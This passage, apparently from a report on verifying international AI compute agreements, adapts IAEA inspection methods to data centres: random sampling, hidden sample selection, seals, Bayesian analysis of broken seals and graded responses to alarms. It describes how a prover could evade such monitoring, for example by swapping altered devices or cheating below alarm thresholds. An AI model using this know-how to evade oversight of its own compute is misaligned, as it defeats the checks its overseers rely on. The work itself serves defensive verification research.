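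Inspectors can also combine quick and thorough checks. The IAEA distinguishes gross defects, where most of the declared material is missing, from partial defects and from small "bias" defects. It divides its sample among two or three methods so that only a few items need the most precise measurement. In a data centre, inspectors could challenge thousands of chips to sign a message, open a few hundred servers and send a handful of parts to a laboratory.

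The expensive end of that range gives little statistical assurance. MIRI's survey considers taking apart ten racks. Even if a laboratory could detect every alteration and found none in those ten, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 26% of all the racks had been altered. If the prover had altered 1% of the racks, the chance of finding an altered one among the ten would be less than 10%.

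MIRI is unsure whether such teardowns favour the defender or the attacker, but argues that they could still deter the prover. An agency that takes hardware away has practically unlimited time to study it, and the prover can't know what the agency would miss. This argument depends on what the prover believes, so it is weaker if the prover's own experts have already searched for the hidden parts and failed to find them.

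### Keeping the sample unpredictable

The formulas hold only if the prover doesn't know in advance which devices the inspectors will pick. Suppose it has altered 100 devices out of 10,000 and learns the list of 300 a day early. On average, only three altered devices will be on the list, so the prover could replace them overnight and defeat an inspection that would otherwise have had a 95% chance of finding at least one.

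If the verifier picks the devices alone, the prover may suspect it of choosing the racks with the most interesting secrets. The two sides could instead commit to random numbers and combine them to pick the devices, as in the design for rewriting packet headers. They should reveal the numbers only when the inspectors are in the hall and nobody can move anything.

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at sites with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week elsewhere, but it may carry out some inspections with no notice. At fuel factories it combines short-notice visits on random dates with "mailbox declarations", in which the operator regularly sends its records to a secure electronic mailbox before it knows whether inspectors will come to check them. A data centre could similarly send a daily hash of its inventory and repair log, which would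 prevent the prover from rewriting the records after the inspectors arrive.

The agency also inspects several sites at the same time, so a state can't move material between them and have it counted twice. Simultaneous inspections would also help prevent the reuse that prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, where they say some dummy servers appeared at two inspections.

Random inspection dates work less well against tampering that leaves no lasting trace. If the prover disconnects a tap for one day a year and then restores it perfectly, 12 inspections on random dates have only a 3% chance of catching it. A seal on the tap's housing would preserve evidence of the tampering until the next visit, provided that the prover can't repair or replace the seal.

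### Flaws that no check can find

If a flaw is invisible to every available check, *s* is zero, and so is the chance of detection, however large the sample. An average value of *s* can hide this problem. For example, inspectors might find only half of all flaws. A second look helps if they missed the rest because they were sometimes tired, but not if the rest are invisible.

Let *h* be the chance that the prover has a method that no check can detect. The chance of detection is then

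P(detection) = (1 − *h*) × (1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ),

where *s* now applies only to methods that the checks can detect. If *h* is 50% and the checks are otherwise perfect, 600 inspections at a 1% alteration rate succeed just under 50% of the time, and inspecting the whole hall would add almost nothing. A prover who can rehearse on a replica will choose the invisible method if it has one. The verifier therefore gains more from a new kind of check, such as measuring power as well as traffic, than from repeating the old one.

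### What one broken seal implies

Suppose a site has 10,000 seals, and accidents break 0.5% of them each year. Inspectors will find about 50 of these broken seals a year, or roughly one a week.

To interpret one of them, the verifier needs an estimate of how likely tampering was in the first place. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the prover will secretly open five housings this year. The chance that the prover opens any particular housing is then 0.1 × 5 / 10,000, or 0.00005. Suppose also that opening a housing visibly breaks its seal 80% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

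P(tampering given a broken seal) = (0.8 × 0.00005) / (0.8 × 0.00005 + 0.005 × 0.99995) ≈ 0.8%.

Accidents would therefore account for more than 99% of broken seals. Even if the verifier were certain that the prover would open five housings this year, tampering would account for only about 7% of broken seals, because it would break four while accidents broke 50. Four extra breaks wouldn't stand out in the yearly total either, since the number of accidental breaks would usually range from about 36 to 64.

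Other records can change this estimate quickly. Suppose 90% of accidental breaks have a matching repair record, but only 10% of breaks from tampering do. If the record is missing, the chance of tampering rises from 0.8% to 6.7%. Suppose also that the video for those hours is missing in 1% of accidents and 50% of tampering cases. If both the record and the video are missing, the chance rises to 78%.

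That calculation treats the two records as independent, but a single power cut could erase both the video and the electronic repair log. The verifier would then be counting one accident as two. Clusters of broken seals can mislead for the same reason. If accidents were independent, the chance of three seals breaking in one month on the site's 150 most important taps would be about 1 in 26,000, but one careless cleaner could break all three in an afternoon.

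### Telling faults from fraud

A prover can try to pass cheating off as a malfunction, but Cankaya also warns that if the verifier treats every technical fault as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. He cites the overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of what ambiguous technical evidence can lead to.

A verifier can use known error rates to test some of a prover's excuses for mismatched results. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors, one giving a rate of up to about one per billion device-hours and the other up to about 30. A site with 100,000 devices runs them for 876 million hours a year, so it should expect at most about 26 of these errors annually. Far fewer should appear in the small share of computations that the verifier repeats. A prover therefore could not credibly blame cosmic rays for 26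 mismatched results in one week.

Repeating the computation also helps identify random errors, which are unlikely to occur twice. A falsified record or a software bug will cause a failure every time, and telling those two apart takes an investigation.

For measurements, the verifier has to choose how large a difference counts as an alarm. The IAEA generally sets the chance of a false alarm in its statistical tests low, such as at 1%. At that rate, 10,000 separate tests would produce about 100 false alarms. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real cheating.

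A prover could exploit the threshold by cheating a little on every item. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* studies nuclear inspections that test the total difference across a group of items as well as each item on its own. Suppose 100 power meters all read low by half their usual random error. No single reading would look suspicious. But averaging 100 readings makes the random error ten times smaller, so the shortfall in the average would be five times the remaining error. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the meters share, such as bad calibration, so inspectors would have to test some of the meters before accusing anyone.

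### A graded response

Since most alarms are innocent, the first response should be cheap and should not destroy evidence. For a broken seal on a tap, the two sides could agree in advance on these steps:

1. Preserve the evidence. Both sides photograph the seal before anyone touches it, keep the pieces, and copy the logs and video made since the last successful check.
2. Compare independent records, including the repair log, the door record and the tap's own output.
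3. Inspect the tap and its cables again, as thoroughly as when they were installed.
4. Replace the tap if its condition is still in doubt, and keep the old one for examination.
5. Widen the sample to other devices that the same people handled, and then to the rest of the site.
6. Refer the matter to a joint body if the two sides still disagree.

The operator should report accidents itself. Under the IAEA's rules, the agency must normally be told by the fastest available means if someone has broken a seal by mistake or in an emergency. An agreement on AI could treat a break that the prover reports within an hour differently from one that inspectors discover months later.

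The IAEA doesn't take a failed seal or camera alone to show that nuclear material is missing. It measures the material again to find out. Where remeasuring would be difficult, it normally uses two containment or surveillance measures from the start, so that one can fail without forcing a new measurement. In the example of 10,000 seals, suppose cameras also watch every housing and are out of action 2% of the time. Video would then cover about 49 of the 50 accidental breaks each year, leaving about one for a full inspection. This works only if the camera shows the housing clearly and the event that broke the seal didn't also disable the camera.

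Past computing is harder to check than plutonium, because inspectors can see whether plutonium is still in its container. Inspecting a tap again shows its condition today, but not what passed through the cable while the tap was unverified. The verifier can still estimate how much computing the prover could have done. A pod of 576 GPUs that went unobserved for two days could have supplied 27,648 GPU-hours, about 0.1% of what Meta's Llama 3 cluster could supply over the 54 days for which Meta reported its faults. Such a gap matters little to a rule against large training runs unless it happens often, but it leaves ample time to copy out a finished model.

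If the inspectors find a device that someone really has altered, they need a much larger sample to estimate how many others are affected. One altered device in a sample of 300 suggests that about 33 of the site's 10,000 devices are altered, but the true number could plausibly be from one to about 180. The IAEA calculates a separate follow-up sample when it finds a defect in the first.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar escalation for ambiguous findings about AI. The verifier first asks for clarification, then runs a focused investigation, sampling the suspicious site, staff or computations more heavily. The cost and disruption of such an investigation also give the prover a reason to avoid careless mistakes. If doubts remain, the two sides could let the compliance tests reveal more information, or let people inspect records that normally only a program may read. At the extreme, the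 verifier would read the prover's code, which would sacrifice the confidentiality the system was built to protect.

In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation, though this would not stop chips at an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues warn that a shutdown could be very expensive. At the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour they use elsewhere, idling 100,000 GPUs costs $4.8 million a day, while idling one rack of 72 costs about $3,500. When accidental breaks happen every week, a pause should normally cover only the racks that the failed device was monitoring.

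They also suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied only with some probability, to deter a prover from hiding one serious violation among many ambiguous ones. An honest site would still break about 50 seals a year, so a fixed fine for each broken seal would punish the site for bad luck. A fairer rule might penalise only breaks the prover failed to report, or a total well above the rate both sides measured during testing.

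For disputes, Baker and colleagues point to the standing consultative commissions of arms control, in which experts from the parties deal with ambiguities before they become accusations. The experts would need evidence that both sides accept as genuine, so each side should sign the photographs and records when they are made, before anyone knows which side they will help. But a commission with equal numbers from two rivals can deadlock, and a guilty prover would benefit from the delay.

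The IAEA's definition of an anomaly suggests a way to limit that benefit. It covers tampering with the agency's equipment, refusal of access, and any failure to meet an inspection objective, whatever the reason. The agency therefore does not have to prove that anyone cheated in order to report that it cannot confirm compliance. An AI agreement could attach a modest consequence to that finding alone, such as keeping the affected racks switched off until inspectors have checked them again. The prover could still blame a malfunction, but doing so would not get the racks switched back on any sooner.
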